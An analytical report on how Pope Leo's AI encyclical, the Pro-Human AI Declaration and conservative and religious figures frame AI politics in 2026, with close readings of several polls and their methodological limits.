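The dispute between Leo and Trump began in April 2026, when Leo criticized the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and it worsened as Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilization, according to RealClearReligion's *The Pope and President Tangle* (2026). Leo blamed war on unnamed leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence". Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy." Vance cited the Church's teaching on just war to support the administration, and the chairman of the US bishops' doctrine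 committee issued a statement defending that teaching.

Several leading conservative Catholic thinkers stayed out of the quarrel. New Lines found that Patrick Deneen and R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things, had written nothing about Trump's attack on the Pope. One person told New Lines that the affair was making Catholic intellectuals "very uncomfortable". Those who kept quiet may have wanted to avoid choosing between their Church and their party, but they may have had other reasons.

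Most U.S. Catholics still viewed Leo favorably after the encyclical, but their opinions divided more along party lines. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports a survey of 1,848 Catholics from 26 May to 1 June, just after the encyclical came out. It found that 78% viewed him favorably, down from 84% in August 2025. The figure fell from 89% to 84% among Catholics who are Democrats or lean Democratic, and from 84% to 72% among those who are Republicans or lean Republican. The share of the Republican group with an unfavorable view rose from 6% to 22%. The changes in that group are too large to be due to sampling error alone, assuming the earlier sample was about as big.

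Catholic Republicans were split over the quarrel, with 39% saying Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, 32% saying Trump had been too critical of Leo, and 11% saying both. Among Catholic Democrats, 70% said Trump had been too critical and 3% said Leo had. Leo was most popular among Catholics who go to Mass at least weekly, at 85%, compared with 73% among those who seldom or never go.

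Republicans as a whole viewed Leo much less favorably than Catholic Republicans did. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 17–20 April (YouGov, 2026), his net rating (favorable minus unfavorable) was +76 among Democrats, +35 among independents and −13 among Republicans. Trump's was +66 among Republicans. In Pew's survey, Leo's net rating among Catholic Republicans works out to +50. The two polls used different methods and took place weeks apart, so the gap of about 60 points is inexact, but these differences probably don't account for all of it. Catholic Republicans would clearly receive a quotation from Leo differently than a Republican rally would. White evangelicals, fewer than half of whom viewed him favorably in May, are somewhere in between.

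The encyclical seems to have had little effect on how people saw the Pope. In the April poll, 55% of adults viewed him favorably and 24% unfavorably. Six weeks later, in the first days after the encyclical appeared, the figures were 55% and 23%.

### Liking the Pope and agreeing with him about AI

None of these ratings measures agreement with Leo about AI. A Catholic may like him because he is American or because he opposed the war, without knowing what he thinks of chatbots, and a Republican who is angry with him about Iran may still share all his worries about children and machines. The fall in his ratings among Catholic Republicans can't be attributed to the encyclical either, because the whole quarrel over Iran took place between Pew's two surveys.

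The nearest thing to a poll on the encyclical is the Economist/YouGov survey of 1,604 adult citizens from 29 May to 1 June (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The pollsters gave people five statements about AI, including two lightly edited lines from Leo, without attributing any of them.

| Statement, shortened | Source | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feels no joy or pain and doesn't know "from within" what love or work mean | Leo | 83% | 7% |
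| We can embrace AI to relieve suffering if we keep our capacity for relationship and love | Leo | 61% | 22% |
| AI will open up new ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% |
| AI will change jobs as earlier tools did, allowing people to do more | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 22% | 50% |

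Leo's 83% and Yudkowsky's 22% are for different kinds of claims, so the gap between them doesn't show that appeals to dignity work better than warnings of catastrophe. Leo's statement describes what AI lacks, and an engineer who is optimistic about AI could accept it. Yudkowsky's is a prediction that everyone will die, which is an extreme version of technocratic risk language even by the standards of AI safety researchers. A fair comparison would use a milder warning and attach the same policy to both statements. Leo's other statement also scored slightly lower than Pichai's promotional one.

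The Pope doesn't ask for a law or a slowdown in either line, and those are the points on which Sacks and Thiel disagree with him. The second line practically endorses AI, with a condition. So the poll shows that many Americans accept some of the encyclical's view of what a human being is, but it doesn't measure support for the encyclical's politics.

The most useful finding, from YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), is that people who liked the Pope and people who disliked him agreed at similar rates with two of his statements about AI, which were shown without his name. The pollsters suggested that his ideas about AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy. That is reasonable for these two ideas when they are anonymous, but the poll doesn't show how people would respond if they knew who wrote them. Scanlon, in *Poll*, reported for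 OSV News that 61% "agreed with Pope Leo", which readers could easily take to mean that respondents knew the words were his.

Leo's public admirers could make it harder to persuade conservatives by citing him. Shortly after the encyclical appeared, an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers posted "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)", as Fauria (2026) reported. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the heads of eight technology companies asking how they would align their products with the encyclical, according to National Catholic Reporter. Support like this spreads Leo's message, but a Republican who first encounters it this way may see it as Democratic politics.

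### The precedent of Pope Francis's climate encyclical

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical in which he called action on climate change a moral duty. American Catholics were already divided by party, with 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believing that humans were warming the planet. Two prominent Catholic Republicans, Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum, replied that popes should leave economics and science to others. Burgum later said much the same about technology.

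Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, interviewed 2,755 people by telephone, 1,381 in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 in the two weeks after. They recruited 711 extra Catholics to get better estimates for that group. They asked how serious climate change was, whether humans caused it and whether scientists agreed, and combined the answers into one score. Before the release, 16% of respondents had heard that an encyclical was planned, and only 29% had heard of it afterwards.

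Awareness of the encyclical was associated with more concern about climate change among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also rated Francis as less credible on the subject. They seem to have resolved the conflict between their Pope and their political allies by trusting the Pope less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where several of the researchers worked, summarized the result as political identity overriding deference to religious authority.

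The study's weakness is that people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. Conservatives who had heard of it probably followed politics more closely than those who hadn't, and politically attentive conservatives may already have been more sceptical about climate change. Li and colleagues adjusted for education and for use of conservative and liberal media, but no adjustment can remove every such difference. They also interviewed different people before and after publication, so they couldn't track whether individuals changed their minds.

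Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and his colleagues ran an experiment instead. They surveyed 1,212 American adults and briefly showed some of them, chosen at random, a photograph of Pope Francis. Seeing the photograph made people more likely to consider climate change a moral issue, and Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict* reported that the effect was particularly strong among Republicans. It also made Democrats feel more personally responsible for causing climate change and reducing it, but the researchers didn't report that effect for Republicans.

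Both results may be right, even though they seem to conflict. Schuldt's team chose which participants saw a photograph of the Pope, so political interest can't explain their result, though it might explain Li's. The two teams also measured different things. A Republican can decide that climate change is a moral question without changing his mind about whether humans cause it, let alone about a carbon tax. Schuldt's participants also saw the photograph without commentary, whereas many conservatives in Li's study would have learned of the encyclical from politicians and broadcasters who were attacking it, and the attacks may have hardened their views.

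Two other studies point to different conclusions. Asheley Landrum and colleagues found that the encyclical worked through people's view of Francis's credibility, which was higher among liberals and lower among conservatives (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2017). In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) surveyed the same people before and after the encyclical's publication. They found signs that Francis influenced Catholics both by changing their factual beliefs and by making them reconsider what is right and wrong. Following the same people is an advantage over Li's design, so it would be premature to conclude that encyclicals only polarize.

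Republicans and Democrats are less divided over the danger of AI than over climate change, which should help Leo. By 2015 most Republicans had rejected the central claim of *Laudato Si'*. In 2026, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 71% of Democrats, so a conservative Catholic can agree with Leo about the danger without breaking with his political allies. But Trump's officials and allies oppose Leo on regulation. If the precedent holds, citing Leo should do more to persuade conservatives that AI is a moral issue than to win their support for a law, and even the moral appeal may weaken if AI becomes another partisan issue.

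The Pope's words may also reach fewer Catholics through their parishes than outsiders expect. In July 2015, a month after the release of *Laudato Si'*, the most publicized encyclical in decades, 40% of American Catholics had heard of it. Only 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. The others who knew of it had relied on the news, friends and politicians.

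Researchers could measure how much Leo's name helps or hurts by adapting an existing experiment. In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Comfort gave 415 people news stories about climate change or poverty that either included Pope Francis or left him out. A version about AI could give conservative Catholics and evangelicals the same argument for the same law, attributed to Leo, a local pastor, or no one.

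## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the call to keep humans in charge

Whether quoting the Pope helps a campaigner depends on what the audience thinks of the Pope. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had helped publicize the evangelical letter to President Trump, tried to get round this problem by recruiting messengers for nearly every audience. The endorsers of its Pro-Human AI Declaration, released on 4 March, range from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Their central demand is that humans stay in charge of AI. Most Americans agree with this demand, but the endorsers mean different things by it, and the institute's poll can't show whether hearing it changes anyone's mind.

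### A closed meeting without the industry

The institute brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, had invited them. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, prominent Trump supporters, and progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several drafting workshops and says the coalition ratified the result in New Orleans. At least 94% of those present approved each position.

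The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests use their size and money to take over the discussion at earlier events on AI and society. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry to a conference in Asilomar, California, where it drew up 23 principles for AI research that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, said that former colleagues now ran companies racing each other to artificial general intelligence, and that the US government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

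The guest list also makes the 94% less surprising. People who think regulators are more dangerous than AI companies, a common view on the American right, had little reason to accept an invitation from an institute that campaigns for regulation.

The declaration's religious and conservative endorsers include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals; Johnnie Moore, who co-wrote the letter to Trump; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. Endorsers from the left include the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

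NBC News reported in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* that more than 40 organizations backed the text at its release. By December the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 313 organizations and more than 900 individuals. These totals are a poor measure of support. An earlier list, in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), repeats several organizations and includes a German research network on extraterrestrial intelligence. Most of the big religious institutions are missing from it. Kim signed as an individual, but his association isn't listed, and neither is any Southern Baptist agency or the US Catholic bishops' conference.

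### Thirty-three principles

| Theme | Principles | Some of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off switches, authority to override, outside review, superintelligence |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | Monopolies, bailouts, shared prosperity, democratic decisions |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Family and faith communities, children, chatbot testing, labels on AI content |
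| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Legal personhood for AI, free speech, religious practice, personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Developers' liability, criminal penalties for some executives, safety standards |

The principles on control are among the firmest in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They say powerful systems must have "mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down", and humans should have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". The declaration also says that companies must not be able to use AI as a "liability shield", and that developers and deployers "bear legal liability for defects", for misrepresenting what a system can do and for inadequate safety controls. It would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific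 consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The superintelligence principle is more specific than the red line in the letter to Trump, where Moore and Samuel Rodriguez rejected machines that "nobody knows how to control" but didn't say who would judge. The principle requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in, so the prohibition would stay if every expert were satisfied but most voters were not. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or whether a poll would count as public buy-in. It also doesn't mention other countries, although the race with China is the main reason American politicians give for not slowing down.

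The signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the declaration's principles, and only the institute signed the preamble. Their endorsements therefore don't necessarily mean that Kim accepts prison for AI executives or that Bannon accepts that society should share AI's profits. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some of the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy.

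The declaration's vocabulary fits the human-control framing. The word "dignity" occurs once, in the preamble. The text never mentions God, and it mentions faith only to say that AI should not supplant "faith communities" or curtail "religious practice". An atheist can therefore sign it, but support for the declaration is not evidence that religious language works. It also uses some technocratic language. Its strictest principle depends on scientific consensus, and another compares chatbots to drugs that need testing before release.

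### Machines that nobody can punish

Conservatives who endorsed the declaration bring an older complaint about power and blame. Bannon said in September that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, compared the issue to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their party.

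The argument about blame is that people behave responsibly partly because others can sue them, jail them or vote them out, and nobody can do any of this to a machine. When a machine takes over a decision from a loan officer or a counsellor, either some other person answers for it or nobody does, and the machine's owner would prefer that nobody did. The developer can say that the model behaved unpredictably, the business using it can blame the developer, and both can blame the customer. Southern Baptists add that God will judge people and not their tools, but the argument doesn't depend on that belief.

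Several of the principles are meant to close this escape route. The ban on legal personhood for AI is the least obvious of them. If an AI system were a legal person, its owner could let it take the blame, much as a dishonest businessman hides behind a shell company with no assets. A traditionalist who believes that only humans bear God's image and a trade union lawyer who has never considered that question can support the ban for different reasons.

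Courts already make manufacturers pay for faulty cars, even though nobody can jail a car. So the argument supports clear liability more than it supports keeping a person in every decision. But liability is little use against the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and fear of a lawsuit won't restrain executives who expect to succeed. Traditionalists who want to forbid superintelligence need a further argument, and many of them base it on their opposition to transhumanism.

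Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, made the strongest form of the charge in Hardin's press release, accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made a similar accusation, and Allen's 2023 book is titled *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. The institute's preamble is more cautious, attributing the desire to alter or replace humanity to "an influential fringe".

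As evidence, the original document ends with a link to "The Merge", a blog post that Altman published in 2017. The post supports part of the charge, since Altman did expect people to combine with machines and thought that was probably the best outcome available. But he presented merging as a way for humans to avoid conflict with a more capable rival, so he was proposing to alter humanity to keep it from losing. A Catholic who holds that body and soul are one would still object. The post doesn't show that Altman wants people gone, let alone that the federal government does.

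Much of the charge's force comes from the word "replace", which can refer to a worker's job, a friend's place in somebody's life, or the human species. The evidence for the first is strong. Tegmark told AFP that AI companies openly say they want superintelligence, which by definition could do every human job (AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026)). The evidence that anyone in charge intends to replace the species is much weaker, but traditionalists don't really need it. A company that cares only about profit could make people unnecessary without having any philosophy about it, and a family in which the father loses his job and the son prefers a chatbot to his friends is just as badly off if nobody intended it.

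### Four things "human control" can mean

The endorsers' favourite phrase covers at least four demands. A law that met one of them could ignore the others.

| Meaning | What the declaration has on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision | People choose "how and whether to delegate" | Which decisions nobody may delegate |
| A working off switch | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | Who holds the switch, and who can order them to use it |
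| Democratic control of companies | Major decisions about AI's role "require democratic support" | Whether that means Congress, an agency or a referendum |
| A ban on some systems | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public buy-in | Who decides that the conditions are met |

Suppose a utility lets an AI system balance a city's power grid by making 40,000 adjustments a day. If an engineer needed ten seconds to approve each one, a day's adjustments would take 111 hours. The utility would have to keep at least five engineers on duty around the clock, and they would soon be approving everything without looking. An off switch would cost less, but nobody would dare use it if doing so cut power to the hospitals. Democratic control wouldn't necessarily make the grid safer, since an elected council could take over the utility and keep running the same system. A ban on superintelligence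 wouldn't apply, because a program that only balances a grid isn't superintelligent.

The meanings can also conflict. Some safety engineers would be fairly satisfied if one chief executive could switch off the world's most powerful AI system, but Bannon and Sanders see that much power in one man's hands as a large part of the problem.

The first meaning is weaker in the declaration than some participants' accounts suggest. Allen told Nguyen that the guests in New Orleans quickly agreed that lethal autonomous weapons should not be solely AI-powered. The published principles mention weapons only once, to forbid systems designed to be able to control weapons of mass destruction. A drone with conventional weapons that picks its own targets would not break that rule.

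The phrase is broad enough that people with opposite plans can endorse it. Pause AI, which wants AI development paused, is on the list of endorsers. So is Johnnie Moore, who had told Trump ten months earlier that he didn't want the AI revolution to slow down. By December the list also included Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* (Shehadi, 2025) had reported his call for limits that keep AI under human control. An executive at a company that builds AI can sincerely want an off switch and outside review while opposing much of what Pause AI wants.

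Aguirre's own proposal is more specific. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he argued for AI tools built for particular purposes, with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. This would rule out the general-purpose, highly autonomous systems that the leading companies are trying to build. Some endorsers would agree with him, but signing the declaration didn't require it.

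### What the poll measured

The institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online with the pollster Tavern Research on 19 and 20 February, between the New Orleans meeting and the release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) includes the full questionnaire. For the headline result, respondents chose between two long statements. Statement A opens with "AI should serve people, not replace them" and then covers human control, concentrated power, children and families, privacy, and accountability for harm. Statement B is that AI progress should move fast, markets should decide what works, and policy should keep barriers low and liability narrow.

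Statement A won by 80% to 10%, with 10% unsure. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 89% chose A. Among Trump voters, 73% chose A and 14% chose B. Most Trump voters therefore support the general direction of A, although Trump's officials have mostly favoured light regulation.

But voters had to accept or reject the whole bundle. A father who worries only about his daughter's chatbot will choose A, and so will a socialist who wants to break up the big technology companies, even if each dislikes half of the other's program. Nobody can tell from the 80% which part attracted voters. The pollsters also asked about five narrower pairs of statements, and support for the institute's side ranged from 69% on concentrated power to 77% on human control. These statements also bundled separate ideas, and the one on human control combined an off switch with honesty about what AI can do.

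The institute paid for a poll about its own principles and was responsible, with its pollster, for the wording of both statements in each pair. Statement B recognizably presents the case for speed but omits the best-known argument, competition with China. The institute also described its results generously. It wrote in the subtitle of its report that more than eight in ten voters want companies "held accountable for harms", but the figure was 72% on the pair of statements about accountability.

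A December 2025 Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach to managing AI's potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred caution and two in ten speed, so most voters' support for caution seems to hold when China is mentioned.

The Fox News result weakens the case that the human-control framing produced the institute's 80%, because Fox News got a similar figure by asking about managing risk. The two polls used different questions and offered different alternatives, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison gives no sign that talk of keeping humans in charge persuades people who are unmoved by talk of risk.

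The institute did not test this directly, though it could have shown half the sample a technocratic version of statement A with the same demands and the same statement B. Javorsky told Nguyen that the poll showed the message was "actually resonating" with real people, but the poll shows only that respondents agreed with the message, not that it persuaded them.

The ratings of individual principles cannot substitute for the missing comparison. Respondents rated each principle separately, and about 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, while 72% agreed that AI development needs independent safety standards and rigorous oversight. The first statement expresses a value and the second describes regulation. Because they differ in much more than their wording, the 11-point gap does not show that human-control language is more effective.

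The order of the questions probably also matters. Early in the survey, 2% strongly disagreed that highly autonomous AI needs independent oversight. More than twenty questions later, 7% strongly disagreed with a similar principle about independent standards. In between, 8% strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children, and few of them can have meant it. Tired or careless respondents may account for several percentage points of any difference between early and late questions.

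The separate ratings are more useful for comparing what people think of the different meanings of human control.

| Principle, shortened | Strongly agree | All who agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can understand, guide, limit and override AI | 68% | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | 69% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 45% | 69% | 24% | 9% |
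| Decisions about AI's role in work and society need democratic support | 40% | 66% | 24% | 10% |

The question on superintelligence came between the questions on overriding AI and shutting it down, so fatigue can't explain why it got at least 14 points less support than either. More people support being able to stop an AI than support banning one, and many are undecided about a ban. The principle on democratic decisions had the least support of the four, though its later place in the survey may have lowered the result by a few points. A campaigner who cites the 83% support for "human control" when asking for a ban makes the ban seem more popular than it is.

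The poll also gives no reason to think that the message appeals especially to conservatives. The institute called Harris voters' support "slightly stronger", but the gap was 16 points, with a sampling error of only about 7 points either way. The message may have moved Trump voters as much as Harris voters, but from a lower starting level, or it may not have moved them at all. The institute's report has no figures by religion, so it doesn't show what evangelicals or Catholics thought.

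### Whether the coalition can agree on a law

Critics of such a broad alliance doubt that people who agree on principles will agree on legislation. The Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 and counted more than 650 people there. Sanders and Bannon spoke from the same stage, and their proposals gave the critics a good example. Curi reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and sell China no chips.

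The two demands could be pursued together. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology its companies could sell there. But Sanders's plan depends on Beijing's cooperation, which Bannon's would make harder to get, so their supporters in Congress would have to decide which demand to prioritize.

Humans First, a campaign group that endorsed the declaration, had already found it hard to work across party lines. In March it held a meeting in a New York church. Allen represented Trump's movement, and one of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work with the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Its new leader, the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, said that cooperation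 had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right work in completely different ways and "our lexicon is different".

Kremer's remark is one organizer's opinion, but if she is right, a shared pro-human vocabulary isn't enough even for people who already agree about AI, at least once they have to run a campaign together. Others seem to have reached the same conclusion. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a progressive campaign group's petition for the same text, attacks billionaires who risk everything to become more "filthy rich". Toscano had recommended the declaration as a defence of the family against transhumanism. Both use moral reframing, apparently without having tested it.

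The church meeting also suggests that such a group can avoid conflict by saying little about divisive policies. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could have an account with a companion chatbot. Some opponents of the bill dislike age checks and digital IDs. Spitfire News found that the organizers barely mentioned the bill to the audience in Manhattan.

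Conservative critics also objected that Humans First was a front. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that initially funded the project with money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused the group of presenting a regulatory program as conservative. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that David Sacks called it "a censorship power play" during the New York meeting. Kremer replied that Humans First was already independent when she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. That answers the charge that she was bought, but a suspicious Republican may care more about the group's origins.

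Coalition members answer doubts about legislation by pointing to the breadth of their alliance. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. She said they would have more reason to be nervous if they heard the same demand from several unions, religious organizations and groups on the other side of the aisle. "And you start with a statement of principles," she said. Javorsky kept hearing in New Orleans that nobody would have the luxury of debating other issues if they got this one wrong. On this view, the members can work together without first settling their disagreements over taxes or China.

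Weingarten's reply is convincing for narrow bills. A law on companion chatbots for children needs a majority only for that law, and a teachers' union and an evangelical association can both lobby for it while disagreeing about superintelligence. The reply is less convincing for liability, where somebody has to decide who pays and how much, and for a ban on superintelligence, where Congress would have to take a position on China. Alan Minsky of Progressive Democrats of America went too far when he told Nguyen he couldn't foresee opposition from the left or right. AFP reported on the day of the release that the institute already faced fierce criticism from the White House for "AI doomerism" that could cede ground to China.

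Members of the coalition have since turned some of the principles into specific demands, though mostly separately. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. At the September assembly Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban the development of superintelligence. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Both the letter's signatories and the bill's sponsors can say they are keeping humans in charge, but the letter would let companies keep building more powerful systems as long as the government approved each one, while the bill would stop them at a fixed point.

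## The Institute for Family Studies survey of competing messages

In December 2025 the Institute for Family Studies showed American voters five statements about AI by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo's statement and least with the investor Marc Andreessen's. The institute had cut the religious parts out of the Pope's statement, so the result doesn't show that religious language works better than the language of technologists. None of the five statements was an expert's warning about risk. The survey is better evidence of which AI policies conservative voters like than of how to talk to them about AI.

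### The institute and its voters

The Institute for Family Studies, based in Charlottesville, Virginia, promotes marriage and family life. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the results of the institute's survey of competing messages. Michael Toscano directs the institute's work on technology and later recommended the Pro-Human AI Declaration as a defence of the family. Lyman Stone directs its work on pronatalism, the view that people should have more children.

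The institute campaigns against preemption and had already polled voters about it three times in 2025. In the last of those polls, 57% opposed adding it to a military spending bill and 19% were in favour (Institute for Family Studies, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 2025). It matters who picked the quotations for the new survey, because the ranking depends heavily on which words represent each side, but an interest in the outcome doesn't make the figures wrong.

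Toscano and Stone write that they tried to word every question neutrally. As evidence, they report that several respondents complained of a bias towards the AI industry, one calling the survey "clearly biased pro-AI". These complaints are weak evidence of balance. Three of the five quotations praise AI or ask for more of it, and people who hate AI will naturally complain about reading them, whether or not the five are a fair selection.

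The survey covered almost 6,200 registered voters, combining a national sample with extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, which vote Republican, and in Michigan, which is closely contested. Toscano and Stone chose states that had important elections coming or already had substantial AI laws. When asked which of four descriptions best matched their view of AI's effect on society, 36% of voters nationally chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Most voters were therefore already worried about AI, which gave its critics an advantage.

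### Five quotations without names

Each voter saw the quotations in random order, so none gained from its position. Besides Leo and Andreessen, the speakers were Senator Josh Hawley, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser.

| Speaker | Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | AI builders should use moral discernment and make systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% | 8% | 32% | +52 |
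| Hawley | So far AI is working against the working man, empowering a rich elite and undermining America | 44% | 18% | 38% | +26 |
| Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve the quality of life | 38% | 18% | 44% | +20 |
| Sacks | America must help its AI companies win by cutting red tape and building infrastructure | 35% | 21% | 44% | +14 |
| Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% | 37% | +1 |

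The neutral shares for Leo, Hawley and Andreessen come from The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026). The shares for Altman and Sacks are 100 minus the other two columns. For each of the three pro-AI statements, more people were neutral than agreed, so many voters had not yet taken a side.

The lack of breakdowns by party and religion matters more for the question of religious and traditionalist voters. Toscano and Stone divide several of their other results by party, but they give the quotation results only for voters as a whole, and they give no results by religion. If half the voters leaned Republican, at most 16% of Republican-leaning voters disagreed with Leo's statement, even if everyone who disagreed was in that half. The share who agreed could have been anywhere from 20% to 100%, consistent with the national figures.

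The only published breakdown is for Utah, where the institute interviewed more than 500 voters. Utah votes Republican, and Latter-day Saints are its largest religious group, so it is the nearest thing in the survey to a religious conservative audience. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) found that only 23% agreed with Andreessen, while disagreement was 17 points higher. Voters split almost evenly on Sacks, with 30% agreeing and 29% disagreeing. Pope Leo's words drew nearly three times as much agreement as Andreessen's, or somewhere below 69%. Utahns were therefore less likely than other Americans to agree with Andreessen, but they can't have been much more likely to agree with Leo.

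### Hawley's speech

Hawley's words come from a speech he gave on 4 September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. The speech is among the fullest statements of the traditionalist case against AI by an American politician, and it covered much more than the four sentences voters saw.

Hawley began with the epic of Gilgamesh, in which a king who fears death finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent, and goes home still mortal. For Hawley, the moral is that human dignity is bound up with frailty. He made the same point in biblical terms, saying that people are creatures, not gods, and that this is not a failing.

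Senator Hawley then accused the leaders of Silicon Valley of repeating the king's quest. He relied mainly on Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who championed transhumanism in the 1950s. In 1957 Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley emphasized the words "a few of us". He argued that because transhumanists want to overcome the ordinary limits of body and mind, they must look down on ordinary people, especially those who do physical work. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", according to the excerpts his office published as *ICYMI* (2025).

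The rest of Hawley's argument was about power. He said smartphones and social media had already moved power from the public to a few companies, and AI would move more. He said it could put 3.5 million truck drivers out of work, and that one chief executive had predicted half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He saw this leading to genetically modified people ruling over the rest, a "caste system" that UnHerd (2025) focused on in its report on the day.

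The weakest part of Hawley's argument is the step from Huxley to today's engineers. People can want to cure ageing without despising the old, just as eye surgeons don't despise the blind, and a eugenicist's remark from 1957 is poor evidence of what people at AI companies now believe. But Hawley hardly needs this step. He said himself that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", and his argument about work and power doesn't depend on the one about immortality.

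This speech relies more on religion than the 2025 letter to President Trump, which based its warning mostly on the views of AI researchers. Hawley reasoned that a people with one God above them should accept "no man or class of men" as their ruler. The rulers he feared were people, however. He mentioned superintelligence in passing but never suggested that a machine might escape its makers' control. When someone reposted the speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter welcomed Hawley as an ally but noted that he "may not be as tuned into AI X-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction, as people there were.

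His proposals still overlap with what AI safety groups want. He asked for government inspection of the most advanced systems, technical standards, and age checks to protect children. He wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, and he wanted Americans to be able to sue companies that use their data. He also wanted states to stay free to pass their own AI laws. More drastically, he wanted only humans to be allowed to drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. If machines came to drive more safely than people, the driving rule would lead to avoidable deaths, and the Vatican's rule on doctors has the same problem.

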